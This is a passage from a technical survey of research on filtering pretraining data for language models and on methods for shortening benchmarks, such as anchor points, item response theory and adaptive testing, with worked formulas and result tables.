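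The text that the filters remove must therefore contain something a large model can use. Mohri and colleagues mixed junk into the unfiltered sample to find out how bad text can get before it stops being useful. They used either random strings, drawn from 10,000 invented words of three to eight letters, or additional web pages with their words in random order. Both kinds of junk raised the loss of the 15-million-parameter model. With larger models, the random strings did less harm and the shuffled pages began to help. At 330 million parameters, after about 11 billion tokens of training, every mixture with shuffled pages beat the sample without them, except the one with eight times as much junk as real text. That mixture's loss was still falling when training stopped. Mohri and colleagues suggest that a shuffled page still carries information about which words occur together. For example, "France"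 and "Paris" appear on the same page even if the sentence that links them is scrambled.

Training on the shuffled pages did make the model worse at predicting the first token of a document, where no earlier text indicates whether the page is shuffled or normal.

Wrong text should be more harmful than garbled text. Mohri and colleagues expect that enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model the wrong capital, and they use a simplified model of prediction to work out when a filter would help. Suppose a model answers a question by a vote among similar training texts. Let p be the share of those texts that give the right answer, and let R be the chance that a wrong text survives the filter, divided by the chance that a right one does. The filter then lowers the loss by

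$$-\log\big(p + (1 - p)\,R\big)$$

If 90% of the texts are right, a filter that keeps wrong texts half as often as right ones lowers the loss by about 0.05. If only half are right, the same filter lowers it by 0.29. A filter that keeps wrong texts twice as often as right ones raises the loss, by about 0.10 when 90% are right. A filter for tidy prose needn't favour true statements, and a very strict one may remove most of the right answers along with the wrong ones. As a rough check on p, Mohri and colleagues searched the crawl for pages with keywords from MMLU questions and had a language model judge them. For astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 pages that supported the correct answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. Results for the other three subjects were similarly lopsided.

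Whether this matters for a real training run depends on scale. For a one-billion-parameter model, unfiltered text overtook the RefinedWeb version after about one pass through a pool of 670 million tokens, three passes through 2 billion, and ten through 10 billion. The crossing comes later with larger pools, but earlier with larger models. Mohri and colleagues fitted curves to these crossing points under two assumptions about training, either 600 tokens per parameter or four passes through the data. Under both, they estimated that the crossing for the full 240-trillion-token pool would come near 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, a measure of the arithmetic in a training run). That is about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current runs, and ten times the 2030 figure in a forecast they cite.

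The projection extrapolates by a factor of 24,000 from pools of at most 10 billion tokens. It compares unfiltered text only with text filtered by RefinedWeb's rules, so it doesn't show at what point a good quality classifier would stop helping. The main evidence is loss, and the trends on three question-answering benchmarks were roughly the same but much noisier. The experiments left out later stages of training and mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network. A small sample also contains fewer copies of the same page than the full crawl does, and a crawl from before 2023 contains little text written by AI. Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important wherever compute is the bottleneck, which is currently the case everywhere.

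Still, evidence from more ordinary budgets points in the same direction. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained over 500 models and found that the best share of text to keep rose with compute, from the top 3% at 10²⁰ FLOP to the top 30% at 10²³. This happened even when the models never saw a page twice, so a shortage of text can't be the whole reason. The researchers think larger models benefit more from variety. The trend complicates the usual practice of testing filters on small models. Li and colleagues found that the ranking of ten datasets at small scales largely carried over to a model of 6.9 billion parameters, but their comparison covered about a 300-fold range in compute, and every run had plenty of fresh text.

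### The compute that selection itself uses

Filtering also takes compute, which comparisons of training sets usually leave out. In *Are Coreset Selection Methods Worth Their Cost?*, Liu and Han (2026) included it for image classification. They tested 11 ways of choosing a training subset on four datasets, in 1,674 runs, and counted the time spent on choosing as well as on training. On CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, they compared the best result each strategy could reach under eight time limits per dataset. A simple strategy did best in all sixteen comparisons, either a random subset with equal numbers per class, a fresh random subset for each pass, or the full dataset for fewer passes.

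Most elaborate selection methods have to scan the whole dataset before they can discard anything, so choosing a smaller subset hardly shortens the selection. On CIFAR-10, selection alone took between 84 and 241 seconds, while the shortest complete training run took 63. On ImageNet, with about 18 GPU-hours available, full-data training reached 66.17% accuracy, random subsets 65.83%, and Herding 64.12%. Herding picks images so that their average features match those of the class, and it used 5.45 of those hours before training began. Selection time wasn't its only problem, since all sixteen small-dataset results stayed the same when Liu and Han didn't count that time.

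They also found that picking the hardest examples can fail badly. When Paul and colleagues' EL2N score, computed after one pass of training, was used to select 5% of CIFAR-10, the subset gave 14.98% accuracy, while the worst of 30 random subsets gave 55.52%. At larger fractions, hard examples often did help. For a fixed subset size, ignoring the compute used for selection, some elaborate method usually gives the highest accuracy, though which one depends on the size.

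These results don't transfer directly to web text. Image benchmarks come already sorted and labelled, with little spam to remove, and text classifiers take far less compute relative to training. Penedo and colleagues used 6,000 GPU-hours to score all 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb, and a developer can reuse those scores for every later model. Li and colleagues estimate that training one 6.9-billion-parameter model on 276 billion tokens takes 7,300 hours on the same type of processor. Liu and Han's accounting is more worrying for heavier methods, such as the 25 quality scores of *Meta-rater*.

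### What a high score stands for

If a quality classifier worked by finding pages like its reference examples, a model trained on its selection should become better at predicting those examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, first published as *The Data-Quality Illusion*, and found that the model often doesn't. They trained classifiers with several reference sets, used them to score pages from RedPajama-V2, a web corpus of 32 trillion tokens, and trained models of 350 million parameters on the top-scoring pages. As the filter grew stricter, accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of simple science questions, generally rose, but the loss on the reference set usually fell at first and then rose again. With two of the reference sets, models trained on the most strictly filtered pages predicted the reference text worse than a model trained on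 unfiltered text did.

The reason lies in what the classifier computes. An ideal classifier ranks a page x by the ratio

$$r(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where p_ref(x) is the probability of the page under the reference distribution and p_web(x) its probability under the web's. Suppose that plain news prose makes up 4% of both the reference set and the web, while worked exercises make up 1% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. News gets a ratio of 1 and exercises a ratio of 10, so the filter takes the exercises first, although news is four times as common in the reference set. In effect the classifier filters the reference set as well, and keeps the part of it least like the web.

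Nait Saada and colleagues checked this by dividing one reference set into ten parts by score. As the filter tightened, the loss fell steadily on the top tenth, which was also the part closest to the benchmark questions, and rose sharply on the bottom tenth. In another experiment, they used a classifier to expand a reference set until it was large enough for training without repeats. A model trained on the expanded set reached 50.1% accuracy. They then filtered the web again with the expanded set as the new reference, and a model trained on the result reached 53.8%, so the classifier's selection was better training data than the set it was supposed to imitate.

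Nait Saada and colleagues propose a stricter test of quality. One dataset counts as better than another if a model trained on it predicts the other's text at least as well as a model trained on the other does. Corpora with different amounts of scrambled text mostly passed this test, since models trained on the less scrambled versions also did better on the more scrambled ones. The classifier's selections failed it. They conclude that such filters bring a model closer to the usual benchmarks and are mainly useful for removing bad text at scale.

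What the classifiers respond to may be partly a matter of style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, ran the Wikipedia-style rewriting experiment that Xu and colleagues cite, using 100,000 FineWeb pages. The average FineWeb-Edu score rose from 1.19 to 1.49. Two similar classifiers gave larger increases, and in all 26 subject areas the rewritten pages scored higher. At the usual threshold of 3, FineWeb-Edu would have admitted about 6% of the pages only after rewriting. (In their abstract Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz give 7% for FineWeb-Edu, but their detailed results attribute that figure to another classifier.)

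Part of the problem is the language model whose ratings the classifier learned to copy. Human raters who followed the same instructions on 100 pages gave scores 0.77 points lower on average. Rewriting had changed the classifier's score a lot on those pages, so the gap may be smaller on typical ones. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz trained no language model on the pages that slipped through, so we don't know whether these would have done any harm. A muddled page rewritten as clear prose may well be better training text than the original. But anyone who wants to get a page into training corpora now knows how to rewrite it. Turki and colleagues are similarly unsure what explains their own gains. A classifier trained only on Nordic languages selected French text that was better for training a model than the text selected by a classifier trained on French. They can't tell whether the Nordic classifier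 had learned a general sign of quality or formatting habits that the reference sets share across languages.

Whether this narrowing is a loss also depends on the model's intended use. Penedo and colleagues compared how well models trained on FineWeb and on FineWeb-Edu predict different kinds of text. The FineWeb-Edu model did better on Wikipedia, academic papers and program code, while the FineWeb model did better on the broad web, on Reddit, and on tweets in African American English. The educational filter improves the data for a model meant to answer exam questions, but it removes some of what a model needs to understand how people write to each other. Mizrahi and colleagues selected pages by their similarity to benchmark training questions, and their models reached the accuracy of models trained on unfiltered data with about a fifth of the compute. When they selected pages for the standard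 benchmarks, the models did best on those benchmarks but lost some of their broader ability. Whether cleaner text is worth the loss of volume depends on what the model is for and how much compute the developer has.

### Toxic text

Toxic text in the training data can teach a model to recognise insults as well as produce them. In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) found a trade-off between making a model produce less toxic text and making it better at identifying such text. Filtering out toxic pages also lowered their models' scores in most areas of question answering. Fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples after pretraining, reduced the effects of such choices but did not remove them.

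Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind DataComp-LM, tested whether that further training changes the result in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on a fixed amount of C4, which is nearly free of toxic text, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up 0% to 25% of the data. Before any treatment, models trained on more 4chan text produced more toxic output. The researchers then applied several treatments, including a prompt asking for respectful answers; steering, which finds the direction in the model's internal activations that corresponds to toxicity and shifts the activations away from it while the model writes; and DPO, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about 13 demographic groups, where lower is better. It also shows the loss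 on ordinary web text, which indicates how much each treatment reduces general ability.

| Treatment | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

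The model trained with 4chan data produced less toxic output under weak steering than the clean model did under strong steering, and it lost much less general ability. With steering, the best proportion of 4chan data was about 10%, and larger shares gave worse results. In Li, Chen and colleagues' explanation, a network has fewer internal dimensions than concepts, so rare concepts share directions with unrelated ones, and steering against a shared direction damages other abilities. They argue that more toxic examples give toxicity a more distinct direction. Consistent with this, simple classifiers that detect toxicity from the model's activations were slightly more accurate for the model trained with 4chan data.

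The study covers one small model and one forum, and the benefit depends on the treatment. After ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the model with 10% 4chan data scored 37.6 for toxicity and the clean model 39.3, a much smaller difference than steering produced. A developer who releases the untreated model would be better off with clean data. Developers can also rewrite the offending passages and keep the rest of the page. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) describes a pipeline that does this, which cut the probability of toxic output in GPT2-XL, a small model by current standards, from 0.42 to 0.18.

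Filtering has worked better when the aim is to keep a model from learning a subject. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), models pretrained on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats stayed ignorant of the subject even when someone tried to train the knowledge back in. Filters for toxic and generally harmful text did not give lasting protection. The paper's hypothesis is that a model can be rude or compliant without precise knowledge but can't give technical instructions without the facts.

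Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used medicine as a stand-in for an unwanted subject and found that removing single tokens did less damage to other abilities than removing whole pages. The filter became more effective as their models grew. On medical text, their largest filtered models performed as if they had been trained with 7,000 times less compute. In the experiments of Mohri and colleagues, by contrast, more compute made quality filters unnecessary. In both cases a larger model gets more out of the text it is given, and whether discarding text is a loss depends on what the developer wants from it.

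## How is a short test chosen so that it still ranks models?

Most published methods for shortening a benchmark follow the two stages that Bowyer and colleagues describe. They first choose the items, then predict a new model's full score from its results on those items. An evaluator can change one stage without changing the other. For example, the score can be predicted from the same hundred items with a plain average, a weighted average or a fitted regression.

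If the kept items have the same mix of easy and hard as the full benchmark, a model's average on them is already a reasonable prediction of its full score. If the evaluator keeps mostly hard items, because these separate the strongest models, every model's average comes out too low and the evaluator has to correct for this when predicting the full score.

### The random sample

The simplest method is to draw the items at random and average the results, which needs no source models at all. Every item has the same chance of selection, so there is no selection bias, only chance error. For a model with true accuracy p, the standard error, or typical size of the miss, on n items is

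$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

as long as the sample is a small part of the benchmark. For a model that solves 70% of the items, a sample of 100 gives √(0.21/100), or about 4.6 points. Roughly one sample in three will miss by more than that, and one in twenty by more than 9 points. The size of the benchmark hardly matters, but the square root makes precision expensive. It takes 400 items to halve the error to 2.3 points and 2,100 items to bring it down to one point.

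Ranking models is somewhat easier than estimating their scores if all models answer the same items, because a sample that happens to be hard is hard for all of them. Suppose model A solves 73% of a benchmark and model B 70%, and that A alone solves 9% of the items and B alone 6%. If each model gets its own 100 random items, the measured gap has a standard error of about 6.4 points. If they share the same 100 items, the standard error falls to about 3.9 points. B still scores higher than A in about 18% of such samples, and the two tie in another 8%.

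An evaluator can remove some of the chance error by sampling within categories. *tinyBenchmarks* (Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues, 2024) uses a version in which the numbers of items from any two categories differ by at most one. MMLU has 57 subjects, so a sample of 100 takes two items from 43 of them and one from each of the other 14. This prevents a sample with six law questions and no chemistry, but it doesn't identify which chemistry questions are useful. The other methods are designed to identify useful questions, and nearly all of them use the score matrix to do so.

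### Anchor points

Many items in a benchmark are partly redundant, because models that solve one also tend to solve another. *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023) uses this redundancy to choose a few items that represent the rest. The study covered six language classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence, and 87 combinations of model and prompt.

For each item, they record the probability that each source model gives to the correct answer. They stretch these probabilities with the function ln(p/(1 − p)), since values confined between 0 and 1 can follow a straight line only over a short range, and then compute how strongly each pair of items correlates across the source models. A K-medoids procedure picks a fixed number of items, the anchor points, so that every other item correlates as strongly as possible with its closest anchor:

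$$\min_{C \subset D} \; \sum_{i \in D} \; \min_{c \in C} \big(1 - \text{corr}(i, c)\big)$$

Each anchor and the items closest to it form a cluster. A new model answers only the anchors, and its score is the average of its probabilities on them, weighted by cluster size. An anchor that stands for 300 of 1,000 items gets a weight of 0.3. This score is an average probability, so Vivek and colleagues use it to rank models rather than to estimate accuracy. A second version fits a straight line for each untested item, which predicts a model's result on that item from its result on the anchor. On a sentiment task with 872 items, they chose 30 anchors using 60 source models. The lines then predicted the answers of Falcon-7B, which was not one of those models, on the other 842 items with 92% agreement.

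Maia Polo and colleagues adapted the method to tasks without fixed answer classes by using only whether each model got the item right. They describe each item by its column in the score matrix, run K-means clustering on the columns, and keep the item nearest the centre of each cluster as an anchor. In the invented matrix from the first section, items 2 and 3 have identical columns, since models A to D solve both and E solves neither, so running both is redundant. With four clusters, one of the tightest groupings is {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 8} and {7}, with anchors 2, 4, 6 and 7 weighted 3/8, 2/8, 2/8 and 1/8.

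| Model | Full score | Weighted score on items 2, 4, 6, 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 87.5% | 100% |
| B | 75% | 87.5% |
| C | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| D | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| E | 12.5% | 0% |

The order is now right, and the RMSE is 9.7 points, compared with 15.8 for the arbitrary subset in the first section. But the example overstates how well the method works, because the clusters came from the same five models that took the test. The clustering criterion also doesn't guarantee the right order, since an equally tight grouping has items 2, 4, 7 and 8 as anchors and leaves A and B tied.

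The method depends on new models succeeding and failing in the same patterns as the source models, which they don't always do. Vivek and colleagues found that correlations learned only from the BERT family, an older type of language model, carried over poorly to other families. They say they have no rigorous theory for choosing source models. When Maia Polo and colleagues tested 40 models specialised in fields such as code, biology and finance, the anchors chosen from right and wrong answers gave noticeably worse estimates. A model tuned for biology can solve hard biology items and fail easy ones elsewhere, which breaks up the clusters.

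### Difficulty and ability

Item response theory, the statistical framework behind exams such as the SAT, replaces the raw pattern of answers with a few numbers. Each model has an ability θ, and each item has a difficulty b and a discrimination a, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. In the two-parameter version, the probability that the model solves the item is

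$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

When ability equals difficulty, p is one half. As θ rises above b, p approaches 1, and it does so faster when a is large. A fitting program estimates the abilities, difficulties and discriminations that best fit the score matrix, usually on a scale where the average model's ability is near zero.

The framework also gives a measure of how much an item helps in estimating a model's ability. If θ changes slightly, p changes at the rate ap(1 − p). The answer itself is a random event with variance p(1 − p). Squaring the rate and dividing by the variance gives the Fisher information:

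$$I(\theta) = a^{2}\, p\,(1 - p)$$

For an item with a = 1.5 and b = 0, a model at θ = 0 has p = 0.5, and the information is 2.25 × 0.25, or 0.56. For a model at θ = 2, p is about 0.95 and the information is only 0.10. The strong model will almost certainly get the item right, so the evaluator learns very little from a correct answer. The next table compares this item with three others.

| Item | Information at θ = 0 | At θ = 1 | At θ = 2 |
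|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 0 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.10 |
| a = 1.5, b = 2 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| a = 3, b = 0 | 2.25 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| a = 0.75, b = 0 | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

An item that separates average models well can therefore be nearly useless for strong ones. The sharpest item in the table gives the least information of the four at θ = 2. The information from each item adds up, and the standard error of the ability estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. Thirty copies of the first item would give a standard error of 0.24 at θ = 0 but 0.57 at θ = 2. To measure a model at θ = 2 as precisely as one at θ = 0, the evaluator would need about 166 copies of that item, or 30 items with a difficulty near 2.

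Maia Polo and colleagues cluster items by their fitted parameters instead of using this information measure. Their version allows several abilities, so one model can be better at mathematics and another at recall. They try 2, 5, 10 and 15 abilities and keep the number that best predicts held-out results. Each item then has at most 16 numbers instead of one per source model. On the specialised models, these clusters lost only a little accuracy.

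The fitted model is also useful for prediction. Once a new model has answered the subset, the evaluator can estimate its ability, compute its probability of solving every item it hasn't seen, and average the actual results with these probabilities. Maia Polo and colleagues call this the p-IRT estimate. With 100 items from MMLU, more than 99% of the average consists of predicted results, so any error in the fitted model goes almost straight into the score. They therefore blend it with the cluster-weighted average:

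$$\hat{Z} = \lambda \sum_{i \in C} w_i\, y_i + (1 - \lambda)\, \hat{Z}_{\text{p-IRT}}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{\hat{b}^{2}}{\hat{\sigma}^{2}/n + \hat{b}^{2}}$$

Here yᵢ is the model's result on item i, wᵢ is the weight of the item's cluster, σ̂² is the typical variance of results across items, and b̂ is an estimate, made from source models left out of the fit, of how far off the fitted model's predictions are. (This b̂ is unrelated to item difficulty.) Suppose the variance is 0.21 and the predictions are typically off by two percentage points. With 100 random items, λ is 0.16, so the observed results count for about a sixth of the estimate. With 1,000 items, λ is 0.66. For clustered items, Maia Polo and colleagues divide the variance by four, assuming that clustering makes the observed average more precise, and λ at 100 items rises to 0.43.

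Maia Polo and colleagues' largest dataset comes from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models on about 29,000 items from six benchmarks. They fitted their method on 75% of the 395 models for which they had results. With 100 items, it predicted accuracy on MMLU to within about two points on average, even when all the test models were newer than the models used for fitting. Across 99 test models from a random split, the error stayed below four points, except for one model with an extremely low score. The researchers expect larger errors for a model that fails simple questions but solves complicated ones, and they recommend refitting regularly with newer models.

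### An item for every band of ability

Kipnis, Voudouris and colleagues (2024), in *metabench*, argue that a few hundred models are too few to fit so many abilities, and that clustering the parameters can leave parts of the ability range poorly covered. They instead fit one ability per benchmark, use far more source models, and choose questions directly by the information measure.

They collected about 152 million item results for 6,875 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, of which 5,055 had run on all six benchmarks. They dropped items that more than 95% of models solved, items whose results hardly varied, and items that barely correlated with the total score. Then they drew 10,000 random subsets of 350 items from each benchmark and kept the one that best predicted the total score, before fitting the item parameters.

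The selection procedure divides the range of abilities into bands that hold equal numbers of models. In each band, it takes the item with the highest information, if that information exceeds a threshold, and removes the item from the pool so no other band can take it. Without the bands, a search for the highest information at an average ability would collect items like the third one in the table above, which give little information about the strongest models. Kipnis and colleagues tuned the threshold to balance prediction error against the number of items. They kept 858 of 28,632 items, with between 93 (HellaSwag) and 237 (GSM8K) per benchmark.

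A plain average over these items would be a poor estimate of the full score because the selection has changed the mix of difficulties. Vivek and colleagues point out that choosing items for how well they discriminate between models tends to exclude the very easy and the very hard ones. metabench corrects for this by predicting full scores with a regression that can fit curves. It predicts the score on each benchmark from the estimated abilities and plain subset scores on all six, because a model that does well on one tends to do well on the others.

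The RMSE averaged 1.24 points for a single benchmark and was 0.58 points for the overall average. The best of 10,000 random subsets of the same size had an RMSE of 0.80 points on the overall average, so careful selection helped, but random items with a fitted regression came fairly close. All of these figures come from held-out models on the same leaderboard. Many models there are fine-tuned versions of one another, which Kipnis and colleagues compare to testing batches of clones, and this may distort the fitted item parameters.

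A short fixed test is also easier to memorise. Kipnis and colleagues fine-tuned three small models on the metabench items, which raised their scores on those items by 5.8 to 8.1 points. On a second version with entirely different items, their scores changed by −0.2 to 3.3 points. They publish both versions so that evaluators can switch.

### Tests that adapt to the model

A fixed subset has to test both weak and strong models, so some of its items will be uninformative for any given model. Adaptive tests avoid this by choosing each item based on the answers so far. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) start with an initial estimate of the model's ability and select the item that is most informative at that estimate. They run the model on it, update the estimate, and repeat until the budget runs out.

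Suppose every item has a = 1.5, items of any difficulty are available, and the initial belief about θ is a bell curve centered on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. The first item has difficulty 0. If the model gets it right, the estimate rises to about 0.49, so the next item has a difficulty of about 0.5. A second right answer moves the estimate to 0.87, and a wrong one moves it back to 0.13. The steps get smaller as answers accumulate.

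Because the test adjusts item difficulty to the model's ability, a weak model and a strong one may both answer about half of their items correctly. Accuracy is therefore meaningless as a score, and the test instead reports an estimate of ability that accounts for item difficulty. An evaluator who wants the benchmark score as a percentage has to convert this estimate.

Hofmann and colleagues fitted the item parameters on 102 pretrained models from the Open LLM Leaderboard and tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six training runs. To check the rankings, they took pairs of benchmarks that measure the same skill, such as ARC and MMLU, used one to predict a model's rank on the other, and recorded the average distance between the two ranks. They also measured how much the score jumps from one checkpoint to the next, relative to the total improvement over training. Lower values are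 better on both measures.

| Items | Measure | Random items, accuracy | Random items, ability | Adaptive items, ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Rank distance | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 10 | Jumpiness | 29.0 | 18.2 | 10.7 |
| 100 | Rank distance | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 100 | Jumpiness | 19.8 | 17.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | Rank distance | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |
| 500 | Jumpiness | 10.2 | 10.9 | 4.9 |

When a test has few items, scoring by ability accounts for much of the improvement in ranking, even if the items are chosen at random. Choosing items adaptively improves the ranking further, but by 500 items the rank distances are nearly equal. The jumpiness still falls by half, which helps a developer tell whether the last week of training improved the model.

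An adaptive test can also stop once its estimate of a model's ability is precise enough. Hofmann and colleagues ended a run when the standard error of the model's estimated ability fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on the leaderboard. On HellaSwag, this took about 20 items early in the training of one model and more than 80 midway through.

The approach has trouble when a new model is better than every source model. Items that no source model solved all receive the same maximum difficulty because their scores are identical. The test quickly moves a very strong model to these items and then has no basis for choosing among them. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that evaluators must keep refitting the parameters with new results.

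Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026), in *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, extend adaptive testing to tasks with graded scores, such as summaries and translations. They still use the logistic curve for the expected score μ, but let the actual score vary around μ with variance kμ(1 − μ), where k is a noise level estimated once for each dataset and scoring method. All items share the same discrimination, 1/√k. They choose items using the information μ(1 − μ)/k, which has the same form as before.

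They also change the aim from measuring each model to separating neighbours in the ranking. To compare models A and B, they divide the gap between the two ability estimates, t_A and t_B, by a combined standard error:

$$z = \frac{t_A - t_B}{\sqrt{e_A^2 + e_B^2}}$$

where e_A and e_B are the standard errors of the two estimates. The cumulative normal distribution then turns z into the probability that A is better than B. If the estimates are 0.8 and 0.5 and both standard errors are 0.2, the probability is about 86%. Reaching two-sided 95% confidence at the same gap would take about 3.4 times as many equally informative items for each model. Models far from their neighbours stop receiving items early, and close pairs get more. Since testing either member of a pair makes the comparison more certain, the procedure weighs the price of each model and tends to run the cheaper one. Pairs that remain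 unclear when the money runs out count as ties.

In the experiments, the adaptive test ranked four held-out models at a time, with a budget equal to about 20 items per model, or 2% of the items on average. Kendall's tau against the full ranking was 0.75, compared with 0.62 for random items on the same budget. Four models make six pairs, so on average the adaptive test put about 0.75 pairs in the wrong order and random sampling about 1.1. The adaptive test correctly ordered 99% of the pairs it ranked with confidence, but it reported ties for 51% of pairs, when only 26% were tied on the full data.

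A fixed subset of the most discriminating items came close, with a tau of 0.71, and did best on four of the nine combinations of dataset and scoring method. It was less reliable when the new models came from unfamiliar families. Balkır and colleagues chose the subset using models from OpenAI, Meta and Google, then used it to rank three models from Mistral, Alibaba and Amazon. On both scoring methods for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the subset ranked them in roughly reverse order, while the adaptive test had taus of 0.57 and 0.87.

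### Choosing items by their content

All of these methods except the random sample need a filled score matrix, which a new benchmark doesn't have. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) use a description of what each item demands instead of past results. OpenAI's GPT-4o rates every item from 0 to 5 on 16 scales, such as logical reasoning and knowledge of the social sciences. Bean and colleagues then drop any scale on which all the items score the same, compress the rest to three dimensions, cluster the items and keep a central item from each cluster.

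Their prediction mixes two estimates, with a weight that works like λ in tinyBenchmarks. The first is the average over the chosen items, weighted by cluster size. For the second, they fit 16 small regressions, one per scale, that predict from an item's rating whether the new model solves it, and average the 16 predictions for every item the model hasn't seen. They also add artificial data points in which the model fails at a difficulty of 20, far above the real maximum of 5. These stop a regression from predicting success on arbitrarily hard items when the model happens to solve most of the chosen ones.

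On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a subset of 0.25%, or about 70 items, predicted full scores with an average error of 3.2 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, 2% of the items gave an average error of 2.9 points. The method assumes that a language model can recognise from an item's text what makes it hard for other models. It cannot detect wrong answer keys or items that every model solves, both of which would show up in a score matrix.

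### What the preparation costs

The methods differ most in what they need before the first new model takes the test.

| Method | Needed beforehand | How it chooses items | How it predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | Nothing | By chance | Plain average |
| Anchor Points | At least 10 source models' probabilities on every item | Centre of each cluster of correlated items | Average weighted by cluster size |
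| tinyBenchmarks | Right or wrong for each source model on every item (about 300 models on the leaderboard) | Centre of each cluster of fitted item parameters | Weighted average blended with predicted results |
| metabench | Right or wrong on every item for more than 5,000 models | Most informative item in each ability band | Regression on abilities and subset scores |
| Hofmann and colleagues | Right or wrong on every item for 102 models | Most informative item for the current estimate | Estimated ability |
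| Balkır and colleagues | Graded scores on every item for 17 models, each at four settings | Most informative item, for the model whose rank is unclear | Estimated ability, with a confidence for each pair |
| Scales++ | 16 ratings per item, no past results | Centre of each cluster of similar demands | Weighted average blended with predicted results |

The number of source models isn't always a strict requirement. Maia Polo and colleagues also applied their method to HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM, where only 30 models had results on every task.

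Bean and colleagues count the total number of model calls as km + ℓN, where k is the size of the subset, m the number of new models, N the size of the benchmark and ℓ the number of calls per item during preparation. Running the full benchmark takes Nm calls. If the subset is small, using it takes fewer calls in total once m slightly exceeds ℓ. This agrees with Balkır and colleagues' break-even point of about 70 model evaluations, since 17 models at four settings make 68 full runs. For Scales++, ℓ is 16. A version that needs less compute replaces GPT-4o with a small trained predictor and rates the whole leaderboard in under 20 minutes.

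Data-driven methods compare less favourably with random sampling once we count the runs needed to fill the score matrix. Consider a benchmark of 10,000 items, ten source models and 100 new models. Filling the matrix takes 100,000 runs. With those runs, each new model could instead answer 1,100 random items rather than 100, which would bring the standard error of a plain average below 1.4 points for a model at 70%. Anchor points would have to match that accuracy with 100 items. The data-driven methods are therefore most attractive when someone else has already published the matrix, as the Open LLM Leaderboard did, or when many more new models will take the test.

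### When people do the grading

Translations and summaries often need human graders, whose time is scarce. The models can answer every item, and an automatic metric can roughly score every answer. In *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, Zouhar, Cui and Sachan use those scores to choose which items people should grade. They worked mostly with data from the annual WMT machine translation contest.

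Zouhar and colleagues tried several ways of rating an item's usefulness. One favours items on which the models' metric scores vary most, since an item that every model translates equally well can't separate them. Another favours items whose metric scores rank the models in the same order as the whole test set does. Others use how much the models' outputs differ, or the product of an item's difficulty and discrimination from item response theory. The researchers then take the highest-rated items (top-k selection), as with the quality classifiers for training text. They acknowledge that similar items add little to one another, but accounting for this did not improve the results in preliminary experiments.

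With equal numbers of items from each subject area, random selection scored 91.3% on a measure that rewards both putting pairs of models in the right order and statistical certainty. The best method, choosing items that rank models much as the full test does, scored 93.2%. For contests that must choose texts before any system has translated them, Zouhar and colleagues trained a model to predict an item's usefulness from the source text alone, and it scored 93.0%.

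In their introduction, they report matching the ranking from random sampling with 70% of the human annotations. In the abstract, they claim more strongly that 70% of the test data gives the same result as all of it. The main experiments compare subsets of 5% to 50% with random subsets of the same size, so the introduction's comparison with random sampling is the safer reading.

Durmazkeser, Okanovic and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations*, choose questions for annotation one at a time, with the narrower aim of finding the best model. They start by treating all candidates as equally likely to be the best. At each step, they pick the question on which the most likely candidates give the most dissimilar answers, ask an expert for the correct answer, and raise the probability of the models whose answers were close to it. Across 23 datasets, the method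 identified the best model with up to 81.8% fewer annotations than the strongest alternative. It needs no past scores, but every candidate has to answer every question in the pool before annotation begins, so it doesn't reduce the cost of running the models.

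## How far can a short test be trusted?

Researchers who propose a method for shortening benchmarks usually compare it with a few others, on benchmarks they picked themselves. Zhang and colleagues compared 11 methods in one trial. Five were already in use: the plain average over a random sample, two versions of anchor points, and two estimates from tinyBenchmarks, one based on item response theory alone and one blended with a cluster-weighted average. The other six were statistical techniques that nobody had yet applied to this task.

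The trial covered 19 benchmarks. Seven came from the Open LLM Leaderboard, with results for 448 models, and six from HELM Lite, with results for 83. Five were older language-understanding tasks with 87 models, and the last was ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 110. For each benchmark, the researchers randomly chose three quarters of the models as source models and treated the rest as new. Each new model could answer only 50 items. The researchers repeated this 100 times and recorded the estimation gap.

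### A random sample with a regression

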